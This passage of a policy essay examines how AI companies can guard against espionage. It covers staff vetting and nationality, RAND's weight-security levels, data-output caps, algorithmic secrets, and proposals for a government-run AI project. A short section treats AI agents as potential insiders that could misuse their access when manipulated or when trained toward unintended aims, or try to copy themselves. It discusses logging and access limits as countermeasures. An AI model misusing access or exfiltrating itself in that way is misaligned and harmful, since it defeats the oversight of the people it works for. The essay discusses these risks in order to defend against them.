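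Government help with vetting has been less visible. In November 2026 military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complained that the help was often one-sided (DiMolfetta, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, 2026). In December the National Security Agency said it was working with AI companies and that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" them (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). It is not publicly clear whether agencies have helped vet any particular employees. A company would be unwise to plan its hiring around government checks until it knows how long they take and what they cover.

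### Should nationality decide who gets access?

People who want to keep nationals of rival states out of AI companies can point to the risk of coercion as well as disloyalty. An engineer from China may be loyal to the company but have parents at home whom officials could threaten, and Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. China also accounts for most of the espionage cases that Kao and Tadepalli compiled. A ban takes little effort to apply, and a candidate cannot avoid it by giving clever answers in an interview.

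A ban on employing Chinese nationals would have smaller benefits than it seems. Suppose that 500 of a company's 5,000 employees are Chinese nationals, and that one in 500 of them is a spy, ten times the rate among their colleagues. The expected number of spies is then one among the 500 and 0.9 among the other 4,500. A ban would remove about half the expected spies, along with 499 loyal employees. Chinese intelligence would probably then put more effort into recruiting the people who remained. The New York Times found that AI companies also face threats from Russia, Gulf states and corporate competitors, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

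The 499 would also need jobs elsewhere, and China is the main alternative to the United States for top AI researchers. It recruits them through state programmes such as Qiming. Any who moved there would take their tacit knowledge and much of what a spy would try to steal.

In 1950 the United States made the mistake of taking away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged Communist ties. It kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of that country's missiles.

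Suspicion based on origin can weaken security in other ways. Staff who feel distrusted have less reason to tell the company when a foreign official contacts them. Colleagues may report a Chinese engineer for working late and ignore an American who does the same. In 2022, the Justice Department dropped the name and approach of its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Several cases against academics had collapsed, and critics had accused the campaign of encouraging bias.

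Khawam and Schnabel instead want companies to judge staff by their contacts and conduct. This approach can catch an American with large unexplained debts as well as a foreigner with ties to an intelligence service. It also lets a company keep a researcher whose only link to China is family there. Groves did much the same when he accepted doubtful foreign scientists as calculated risks and kept investigating them. The objection is that a good spy will hide the contacts that matter, and that no check at hiring can find someone who becomes a spy later. The approach therefore depends on continued checks throughout employment. It can also become a nationality test in practice if reviewers count every relative abroad as a risk.

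A third option is to make it easier for trusted researchers to gain permanent residence and citizenship. Permanent residents are exempt from the deemed-export rule, so a faster green card would spare the company a licence application and protect the employee from an order like the one in June. It would also give researchers a reason to stay, and people whose close family can join them are harder to threaten. But citizenship does not guarantee loyalty. Klaus Fuchs was already spying for the Soviet Union when he became a British subject in 1942, and most of the spies in Herbig's study were American citizens. Citizenship also normally requires five years of permanent residence, which only Congress could shorten.

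Contacts and conduct are the best guide available for most decisions about access, provided that a person reviews each case and family ties alone do not count against anyone. Granting foreign staff residence faster would make this policy cheaper to run. Nationality should decide access only where the law requires it, as with some weapons tests. The case for a wider ban based on nationality would be stronger if investigators found that a foreign state routinely succeeded in coercing its citizens inside AI companies. Coercion was rarely the main motive of the American spies Herbig studied, but few of them were citizens of a foreign state that could coerce them.

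### Support, reporting and departures

Anthropic warns in its share filing that foreign states and competitors could pressure staff after they join, according to Constantin. An employee under such pressure needs to be able to ask for help without losing their job. A company could promise that reporting an approach will never by itself reduce someone's access, and could offer a lawyer for visa trouble or a confidential loan for debt. Some employees who took the loan would never have been tempted to spy, but helping them would do no harm.

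Staff will find the promise hard to believe if the person who hears these reports also looks for traitors. Constantin describes "internal risk" jobs at Anthropic, in which people from the intelligence agencies watch the company's own staff. It would make sense for someone else to take the first call and pass on only what the investigators need. The investigators should be in the top group for vetting, since Robert Hanssen used that kind of position to protect himself. Staff also need a separate way to raise worries about a model's safety, or a company may treat its critics as suspected spies.

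In Ma's article, Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, lists some signs that a new friend may be a spy: the relationship moves unusually fast, or the friend keeps asking about sensitive business, wants to meet influential colleagues or encourages secrecy. Innocent relationships often look the same, so these signs are more useful for teaching people to protect themselves than for judging colleagues.

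O'Neill also recommends giving others a way to step in when an executive will not listen. Suppose a chief executive is having an affair with someone suspected of working for a foreign intelligence service. Whether or not the suspicion is correct, a security officer who reports only to the chief executive is badly placed to raise it. Letting that officer go directly to the board would solve this part of the problem.

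Departures need as much care as hiring. Linwei Ding began taking Google's files long before he resigned, so when somebody gives notice, a company should review many months of their downloads, not only the final days. If 15 per cent of the imagined company's staff left each year, it would have 750 departures, or about three every working day. Software could check most of them. Only about 15 would come from the top group, so an investigator could review each of those by hand.

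California does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a company can demand its files back but cannot stop a researcher from joining one. When a researcher leaves, the company can end their access promptly, explain which information is still secret, and avoid the kind of humiliating exit that Shaw and Sellers describe.

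## How can AI models and computing sites be protected while they expand?

Even careful vetting will miss some spies, so an AI company also has to limit what its staff can copy. Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets in one respect, because they are very large files on machines that the company can control. But the company needs a copy at every site that trains or serves the model, and it keeps opening new sites.

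### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. It describes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level below and including all of that level's measures. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, many of them from AI companies or government, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

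| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, login with more than a password, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few storage places, few people with access, approval by two people, an insider-threat programme |
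| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Physically separate storage, hardware caps on outgoing data, encryption during use, no phones nearby |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody alone with the system, equipment only from highly trusted suppliers |

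SL3 is the first level to address insiders, but a foreign state can recruit an employee and support them with all its other resources. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an ordinary technology company with only SL1 protection. They gave the most capable states a better than 80 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights by bribery, and the same chance by getting their own candidate hired. For criminal groups and others with similar capabilities, the estimates were 60 to 80 per cent for bribery and at most 20 per cent for a planted candidate. These are rough averages of opinion, but if they are close to right, a company facing a determined state should plan as though it already employs a spy.

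RAND recommends several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It calls for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a one in ten chance of failing, two would fail together once in 100 attempts and four once in 10,000. This calculation understates the risk from insiders, because an employee's job may give them legitimate access through several layers at once.

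### What the SL5 standard adds

RAND described SL5 only in outline. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, published a first draft of a fuller standard in March 2026. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It covers only the measures that a company has to start years in advance.

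RAND covered only the theft of weights. The draft also covers unpublished research, a model's input and output data, and sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues chose this wider scope because they mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and a rival might want to damage the model even if it could not copy it.

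The design has an outer and an inner part. The outer part is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can link several buildings, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

The inner part consists of "weight enclaves", which hold every machine that handles the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave sits inside a single building. It runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and researchers cannot enter new code during a session. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and staff must carry larger amounts between enclaves on encrypted drives. AI models can still design and run experiments, but the experiments run on confined machines in the outer network.

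The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets. They have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray electronic signals, and double doors that control entry. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present.

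The draft's main weakness is that a company's own security chief certifies its rooms. A chief executive in a hurry to open a site could pressure that person. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives any real assurance.

### Where companies stood in 2026

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few had begun some SL4 measures and others were well behind. About a year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. The two estimates suggest progress of perhaps one level in a year, but neither is based on a public audit.

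The companies' documents describe measures and intentions more than results. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists two measures of the kind that RAND puts at SL4: allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing data. But Anthropic enforces the data limit in its network, not in hardware, so it falls short of RAND's version. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises extra security during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, but gives little detail about what it would do or when.

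Recent lapses suggest that even SL3 may be too high a rating. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, on the day the company released it to selected partners. In March Anthropic had accidentally revealed the model's existence through a badly configured publishing system, and had also exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than possession of its weights, but a company at SL3 should be able to control its contractors' access.

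### Limiting what an insider can take

The simplest protection is to give very few people access. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with capped output, at most 50 work with the weights freely in an isolated room, and at most 20 make copies. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, a group of 20 has a 2 per cent chance of containing one. If a foreign service targets the group and the rate rises to one in 100, the chance is 18 per cent, so its members still need watching.

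Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, because most research does not require anyone to read the weights directly. For example, a researcher who wants to retrain a model can send instructions to a program that does the work and returns only the results.

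Restricting people's access to model weights does little good if spare copies are left unsecured. At SL3, a company keeps its weights in a few central places, and researchers cannot make copies for their own convenience. Setting up a new data centre does require a copy, so RAND proposes that several people, including a senior executive, approve the copying each time and set the number of copies in advance.

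Two people should also have to approve changes to the software that guards the weights, since a spy who can alter that software can copy the weights without permission. At SL4, RAND also calls for a delay of at least 24 hours before such a change takes effect. The delay gives other staff time to notice the change and makes it harder for someone who has taken over two employees' accounts to push it through overnight.

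Logs record who did what, but a spy with an administrator's powers may be able to erase them. At SL4, logs go over a one-way connection to a separate network where nobody can edit them, but somebody still has to read them. Google questioned Linwei Ding about his uploads some 19 months after they began.

A company can easily encrypt stored weights, but protecting them during use is harder because a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who controls the server at that moment may be able to read them. Under confidential computing, the chip creates a key that never leaves a protected area inside it. It decrypts the weights only there, runs only approved code, and releases only the model's answer. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a strategic next step, though in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use. It had improved by 2026, but Thiergart and colleagues note that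 Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and that vendors did not claim their commercial products could withstand physical attack.

#### Capping outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data works even if every other measure fails and nobody notices. A file of $S$ bytes, sent over a connection that carries $r$ bits per second, takes

$$t=\frac{8S}{r}$$

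seconds to leave. One terabyte is $8\times10^{12}$ bits, so it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. RAND's example for SL4 is much stricter. It would let no more than 5 per cent of the size of the weights leave in a year, which for a one-terabyte model is about 13 kilobits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Time to copy a tenth of it |
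|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 13 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |

The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. A compressed copy can work almost as well as the original, and RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. A cap of one megabit per second therefore gives a company days or weeks to catch the thief, while the SL4 cap could make the theft pointless, since a better model would probably be available by the time the transfer finished.

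A cap on data removal has to apply to everyone combined as well as to each person. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might receive a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one spy would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but an attacker controlling 50 accounts would need 20 months, and could remove 100 gigabytes in two months.

Strict caps on outgoing data can conflict with a company's need to sell its product. If a popular service sends its customers 10 megabytes of text every second, it sends a terabyte in 28 hours, so a single strict cap would shut it down. RAND proposes giving customers a separate, very simple connection that accepts and returns text, and keeping the caps for staff who need more flexible access. At SL4, however, it applies the hardware cap to all continuous connections, including the one for customers.

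Experts who spoke to RAND disagreed heatedly about output caps. Some said caps were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Both could be right about different uses. A model that does research inside the company may produce a few pages of conclusions a day, whereas a public chatbot produces text constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more of the processing inside the enclave, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves. They accept that a cap fails if the model is not much larger than the output its users need.

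### Secrets that fit in someone's head

None of this protects an algorithmic secret, which a researcher can memorise and take out without any connection. Even the 13-kilobit connection would carry a page of notes, about 3,000 bytes, in two seconds.

RAND later extended its scale to these secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that the secrets exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company cannot lock them all away in one place. Someone can give one away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. The experts consulted for the study thought that exploiting careless or disloyal staff was highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

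Secret methods for developing language models are worth protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, somebody who stole a year's worth of methods could get nearly three times as much out of the same chips.

The main defence is compartmentalisation. At the lower levels, this means labelling sensitive work and sharing it only with those who need it. At the highest levels, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, it could mean isolated offices and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These rules would disrupt a research group more than weight security does, because they restrict ordinary conversation. A company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its methods only at level 2, but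 a competitor with enough chips and good researchers would then target the methods.

Some companies have started by restricting access within their offices. Constantin reports that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its buildings, and puts private and public meeting rooms in areas with different access rules. Meta keeps most of its staff out of its Superintelligence Lab. Such barriers stop people from overhearing things by accident and make it easier to question someone who is in the wrong place, but they do less to stop an insider who has a legitimate reason to be there.

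Searching rooms for unauthorised devices would also help. RAND recommends doing this on data-centre premises about once a month from SL3 upwards. A monthly search would have had only about a one in 15 chance of finding the recorder at OpenAI, which was apparently in place for two days. For the few rooms where senior people discuss everything, a check before each important meeting would make more sense.

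### Building, renting and buying

Expansion brings in people and equipment that no researcher ever sees.

**Construction crews** seldom need to know anything secret, so need-to-know rules work as well for them as they did at Hanford. The main risk is what they might leave inside the building. High turnover makes it hard to check everyone. A crew of 2,000 that replaced 20 per cent of its members each month, as Hanford's did, would involve about 9,000 people over 18 months. Modern turnover may well be lower, but it would still be more practical to control the materials, watch the work on the most sensitive rooms and inspect the walls before anyone closes them.

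**Rented data centres** depend on the landlord's staff and suppliers. At SL3, RAND calls for machines not shared with other customers, and guards who work for the AI company or a specialist firm rather than the building's owner. At SL4, the company needs at least its own room, which RAND suspects ordinary cloud contracts cannot provide. Even then, the room may share power, cooling and fire-suppression systems with the rest of the building, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to separate them. A company that is short of chips may take whatever space is available and discover these problems afterwards.

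**Chips and other equipment** could arrive with hidden changes made in a factory or warehouse. The draft SL5 standard has companies keep a list of their suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, test a sample of AI chips before accepting them and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. It also recommends buying from several suppliers where possible, though few firms make the most advanced AI chips. Training data from outside could also contain material designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues propose isolating such data until the company has screened it, but they admit that no current method reliably detects a skilled attack.

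**Foreign sites** pose a different problem because the host government may be the threat. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the model weights in secret, but it warns that companies will find it much harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Such a government could order the guards to let it in instead of relying on a spy. The best protection is probably to keep the most valuable weights at home and run less sensitive models abroad.

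**Maintenance contractors** keep coming after the builders have left. If a site has 100,000 AI chips and 3 per cent fail each year, about eight need replacing every day, and each replacement has to be checked. Under the SL5 draft, someone from the highest vetting tier must escort every outside technician continuously, and staff must log everything the technician does. The escorts would be among the most expensive people on the site to vet, and they could do little else during the visit.

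More sites also increase the risk of losing a model's weights. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing them in a given year, a company with ten sites would have about a 40 per cent chance of losing them at least once that year. A company can limit this risk by keeping its best model at two or three well-protected sites, though this means giving up some speed and capacity.

### What has to be settled before building

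Some of these measures are easy to add later. A company can cut the number of people with access in a week and install better logging in a few months. Others depend on decisions that architects and chip designers make early. Shielding has to be built into a room, and a site's layout determines whether an intruder can reach the most sensitive area before guards detect them. Security features have to be in a chip's design before manufacturing starts, so AI companies must ask suppliers for them years ahead.

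The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding that they need it. In May 2025, however, Thiergart said the work needed to happen within one to two years and was probably already about three years late.

The largest AI data centres take less than two years to build, so a company that starts building in early 2027 could have a site running before the end of 2028. If its plans leave out the shielding and the separate rooms, the company will probably have to rebuild part of the site or do without SL5 there. It could protect just one hall in an otherwise ordinary data centre and keep its most sensitive model there. Planning that hall now would cost much less than converting a working one later.

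RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before paying for the next. But it says a company that must move up several levels within a few years should immediately start on the higher-level measures that take longest to put in place.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now do much of the work at these companies, often with the same access as the employees who use them. An agent that can read internal documents, change code and run experiments is in the position of an insider, whether or not it has motives. It could misuse its access because an outsider manipulated it or because training gave it aims its developers did not intend.

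Writers on personnel security therefore propose treating AI agents as insiders. Martin and Mercer apply personnel security methods to AI systems, and Thiergart calls the models a new type of insider threat. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies keep an inventory of every model they use internally and assess what each can access. Some of these models deserve particular care because researchers have removed their safeguards or trained them to behave badly for an experiment.

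Several of the security measures used for people also work for AI agents. A company can give each agent its own account, with only the access its task requires, and log what it does. In place of background interviews, it can run the same test on an agent thousands of times. The two-person rule works poorly for agents, because two copies of one model share the same faults and may make the same mistake. An agent should not count as the second person for anything that involves copying model weights.

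Many of the barriers in the SL5 draft would hinder a model trying to copy itself as much as they would hinder a human thief, but the draft leaves measures specific to such models for a later version.

### Costs and doubts

For SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. That would be 265 people at a company of 5,300, the size of Anthropic in September 2026. SL4 also gives the security team a veto over products and working arrangements, which managers may find harder to accept than the cost of the salaries.

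Research would also slow down. Much of the popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so it does not meet RAND's conditions even at SL3. Researchers would have to rewrite it or use it in an isolated room. This would affect safety researchers in particular, since many of them study models' internals directly.

Strict conditions could also drive people away. The policy analyst Dean Ball said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers would go to work at a start-up if a project told them to live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, replied that most work at an AI company does not require reading the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. That is a good answer for weights but a weaker one for algorithmic secrets, which most of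 the research staff need to know in part. Thiergart herself expects government-style compartmentalisation to reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

A company also probably cannot reach SL5 alone. RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and expected that companies would need help from the national security agencies. The agencies have intelligence about attackers and access to stronger encryption devices, and they can vet staff against records that no company can lawfully search. Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5, in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The government could provide such help without running the research.

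Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states, while others thought SL3 was enough against anybody. Outsiders have little evidence to decide between them, because successful operations of this kind usually stay secret.

Even if the pessimists are right about SL5, SL4 would be worth having. The leading states can carry out more than 100 ordinary operations a year but can give top priority to only a handful, so a company that stops the ordinary ones forces an attacker to use scarce resources and choose between targets. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the internal models whose theft would do the most harm. This would cost less than hardening the whole company, and would show how much the security rules slow people down before they apply to everyone.

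## Would a government-run AI project be more secure?

RAND thought AI companies would need government help to reach its highest security level. Some people go further and argue that the government should run the most advanced AI research itself, as it ran the Manhattan Project. A government project would have intelligence and legal powers that no company has, but it would have to recruit from companies that foreign intelligence services are already targeting.

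### Three proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, made the best-known case that a government-run project would be more secure in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that the government would be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He wanted data centres, including those that only run finished models, to have no outside connections and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would work in sealed rooms like those in the SL5 draft. They would need clearances, take regular integrity tests, accept constant monitoring and have much less freedom to leave.

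In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental work. It called for giving AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and priority for their orders, but did not specify sites, clearances or staff.

The most detailed design is in *America's Superintelligence Project* by Harris and Harris (2025), the founders of Gladstone AI. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and blacked out parts of the published text. They propose putting data centres and research offices on empty land far from cities and vetting staff in a new way. Private firms would do the checks faster than the government does, using online and advertising data that official investigators often ignore. Some foreign researchers would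 be admitted by expanding an existing scheme, the Limited Access Authorization.

This project would be only partly government-run. Harris and Harris suggest that the Department of Energy supervise it, but most of the specialists they asked, including some officials, doubted that the government could manage such fast-moving research from day to day. The AI companies would manage the research instead. Investors would share the profits from any models that were safe to sell, while the government paid for security and oversight.

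### The security case

The government's greatest advantage is intelligence from abroad. Investigators identified Klaus Fuchs from Soviet cables that American codebreakers had decrypted, which no company could have done. Harris and Harris want the project to have an offensive counterintelligence team to disrupt foreign intelligence services before they reach it.

A government project could also impose heavier penalties. Linwei Ding received less than a year in prison for stealing Google's trade secrets, whereas passing classified defence information to a foreign government can carry a life sentence. The government could demand more intrusive vetting than a private employer can and apply the same rules to everyone. Aschenbrenner points out that a company may not want to accept a 10 per cent slowdown for better security if its competitors do not, although the country would gain if they all did.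 Binding rules for private companies could also solve this problem.

Aschenbrenner cites one unnamed expert's estimate that China could probably steal an advanced model's weights from a company if this were its top priority, even after a crash effort on security. The expert thought that reducing the chance below 10 per cent would take more or less a government project. This is one person's guess, and the government's record is mixed. Most of the spies in Herbig's study had clearances, and Aschenbrenner himself mentions that hackers stole 22 million clearance files from the government. A new project would create more such files, listing the debts, relatives and weaknesses of the people a foreign service would most like to recruit.

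Merging several companies' research would leave fewer organisations to protect. Suppose that five companies each have 100 people with broad access, and one such person in 100 is a spy. The chance of at least one spy among the 500 is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99\%$$

A single project with 100 such people would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one spy. But a foreign service that had divided its effort among five companies could concentrate on one project. If this raised the rate of spies to five in 100, the chance would return to 99 per cent, and a spy could take the combined secrets of all five companies.

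### How centralising could make things worse

A government project that recruited from the AI companies might also bring in any spies already working there. If Harris and Harris are right that China has penetrated every leading laboratory, the project would start with the same problem the Americans had when Fuchs arrived with the British scientists. It would depend on its own vetting to find spies the companies had missed.

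Vetting would also cause delays, as AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or years. If 3,000 researchers each waited six months, the project would lose 1,500 person-years of work. Interim clearances would save much of that time, but the checks would be weaker.

Many AI researchers could never get a full clearance. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a senior researcher at one American laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born. Former intelligence officials told them that China puts pressure on people through relatives there, starting with small penalties such as limits on healthcare and sometimes ending in imprisonment. This is a serious reason for caution, but it applies to people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers the project rejected could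 take what they knew to a competitor or another country.

A single large site would also be an obvious target. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that a project of this size could not hide its electricity use. Spreading it over several states would not help much, because intelligence specialists thought the connections between the sites would be too vulnerable. Former special forces soldiers who inspected an existing data centre judged that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Fixing that weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but there are probably others.

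Sabotage could also lead to theft. If an attack closed the secure site, the project would have to stop work or move its models somewhere less secure. Today, an attack on one company leaves the others working.

Rivals might try to stop the project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, extend to bombing data centres. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

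Harris and Harris reply that China would be just as likely to sabotage a private company that came close to superintelligence. That may be true once a company is that close, but a government project would reveal its purpose years earlier. Their plan also includes disrupting Chinese AI projects, which they admit could lead to escalation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing detailed responses in advance to threats of military action and to the theft of model weights.

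In the same study, Harris and Harris recommend planning for attempts by insiders to seize power. Good security limits how many people have access, so a successful project could leave a handful of people in control of an extremely powerful technology. They would therefore protect whistleblowers and let overseers speak directly to researchers, a channel Congress lacked during the Manhattan Project.

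### Mistaken races

All three proposals assume that the United States is in a race with China. American officials have twice begun crash programmes because of similar beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

Many of the scientists who pressed for an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 German leaders decided against a large bomb programme, partly because they thought it would take too long to affect the war. The Manhattan Project was just starting then, and most of its work took place after Germany's decision.

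In the late 1950s, American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and hurried to build their own. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that a secret estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles, at a time when the United States had about 40.

If Americans are making the same mistake about China, a crash project would speed up a dangerous technology and might start the race they fear. The evidence of competition is stronger this time, because Chinese companies publish capable models and China has announced large investments in AI. But that does not prove the Chinese government is rushing to build superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that it probably did not yet take AGI fully seriously. Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival,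 as the CIA did with the first Soviet bomb. The sensible response is to find out what China is doing before starting a crash project, and to protect the existing research either way.

### How well the Manhattan Project comparison holds

The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret from the public until Hiroshima, although Soviet intelligence knew about it. A government could not hide an AI project even from the public, because its electricity use and the disappearance of well-known researchers from public view would reveal it. The project's leaders would have to assume that every rival knew its location.

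The Army was the only customer for the atomic bomb, so nobody had to give the public access to it. AI companies earn money by letting outsiders use their models, and according to AI Frontiers, outsiders can use a model's answers to train a smaller one to imitate it. A project that sold nothing would avoid this risk, but the government would have to pay for everything. Harris and Harris cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That is about 1 per cent of American economic output, compared with about 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year.

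Many scientists accepted censorship and isolation because of the Second World War. Harris and Harris expect that many AI researchers would accept similar conditions because they see their work as a calling. Some probably would, but people often tell an interviewer they would make a sacrifice and then decide against it. The war did not guarantee loyalty, however, since several atomic spies thought they were helping an ally.

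A stolen atomic bomb design was useless without uranium and huge factories. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and DeepSeek's chief executive has called American export controls on them the main limit on Chinese progress. But running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one. The Manhattan Project also did not have to buy essential parts from the Soviet Union, whereas the United States depends on China for some data-centre equipment, which gives China a way to delay or tamper with an AI project.

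Scientists on the wartime bomb project had no competitor to join, because no other American employer was building a bomb. An AI researcher who disliked a government project could join a private company, unless the government had closed or absorbed every such company. Even then, foreign companies would be hiring. Aschenbrenner's limits on leaving might keep people in the project once they had joined, but would probably discourage many from joining.

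The comparison is therefore weakest on recruitment and concealment, which matter a great deal to a project's security. It is more useful for vetting foreign scientists and dividing up information, where the problems are much the same.

### The middle course in 2026

By December 2026 the government had chosen to work with private companies instead of replacing them. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

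*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole system. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, The News International, 2026).

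These terms could help against an AI agent that misuses its access, but none of the reported terms covers vetting staff or catching spies. An auditor could therefore find that every required control worked, even if an employee was copying the company's research for a foreign government.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies promised to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee review by the same date. They have not set a deadline for the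 auditors to finish.

Earlier measures were also mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse and a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The government and companies agreed on a framework in August but kept it private, Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked Trump to publish the framework.

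| Measure | What it covers | Is it binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret and espionage laws | Theft and spying | Yes |
| Export rules | Access to controlled technology by foreign staff | Yes |
| June executive order | Review of models before release | No |
| NSPM-11 | Partnerships with agencies, possibly including help with vetting | No, though agencies had to develop them |
| August framework | Government review of advanced models | No |
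| White House Accord | Model controls, audits and board oversight | No |

NSPM-11's offer of government help is therefore more relevant to espionage than the accord is. It could give companies some of the benefits of a government project, such as warnings based on foreign intelligence, without putting all the research in one place. But it depends on companies asking for help and agencies having time to give it.

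A stricter version would make protection compulsory only for the most dangerous models. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes leaving low-risk models unregulated and requiring safety evaluations and some secrecy for those in the middle. Companies with high-risk models would need government-audited data centres and staff with federal security clearances, and the government would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. This would preserve competition, and most employees would not need a clearance. It would not solve the problem of foreign researchers, because many work on the models that would need the most protection.
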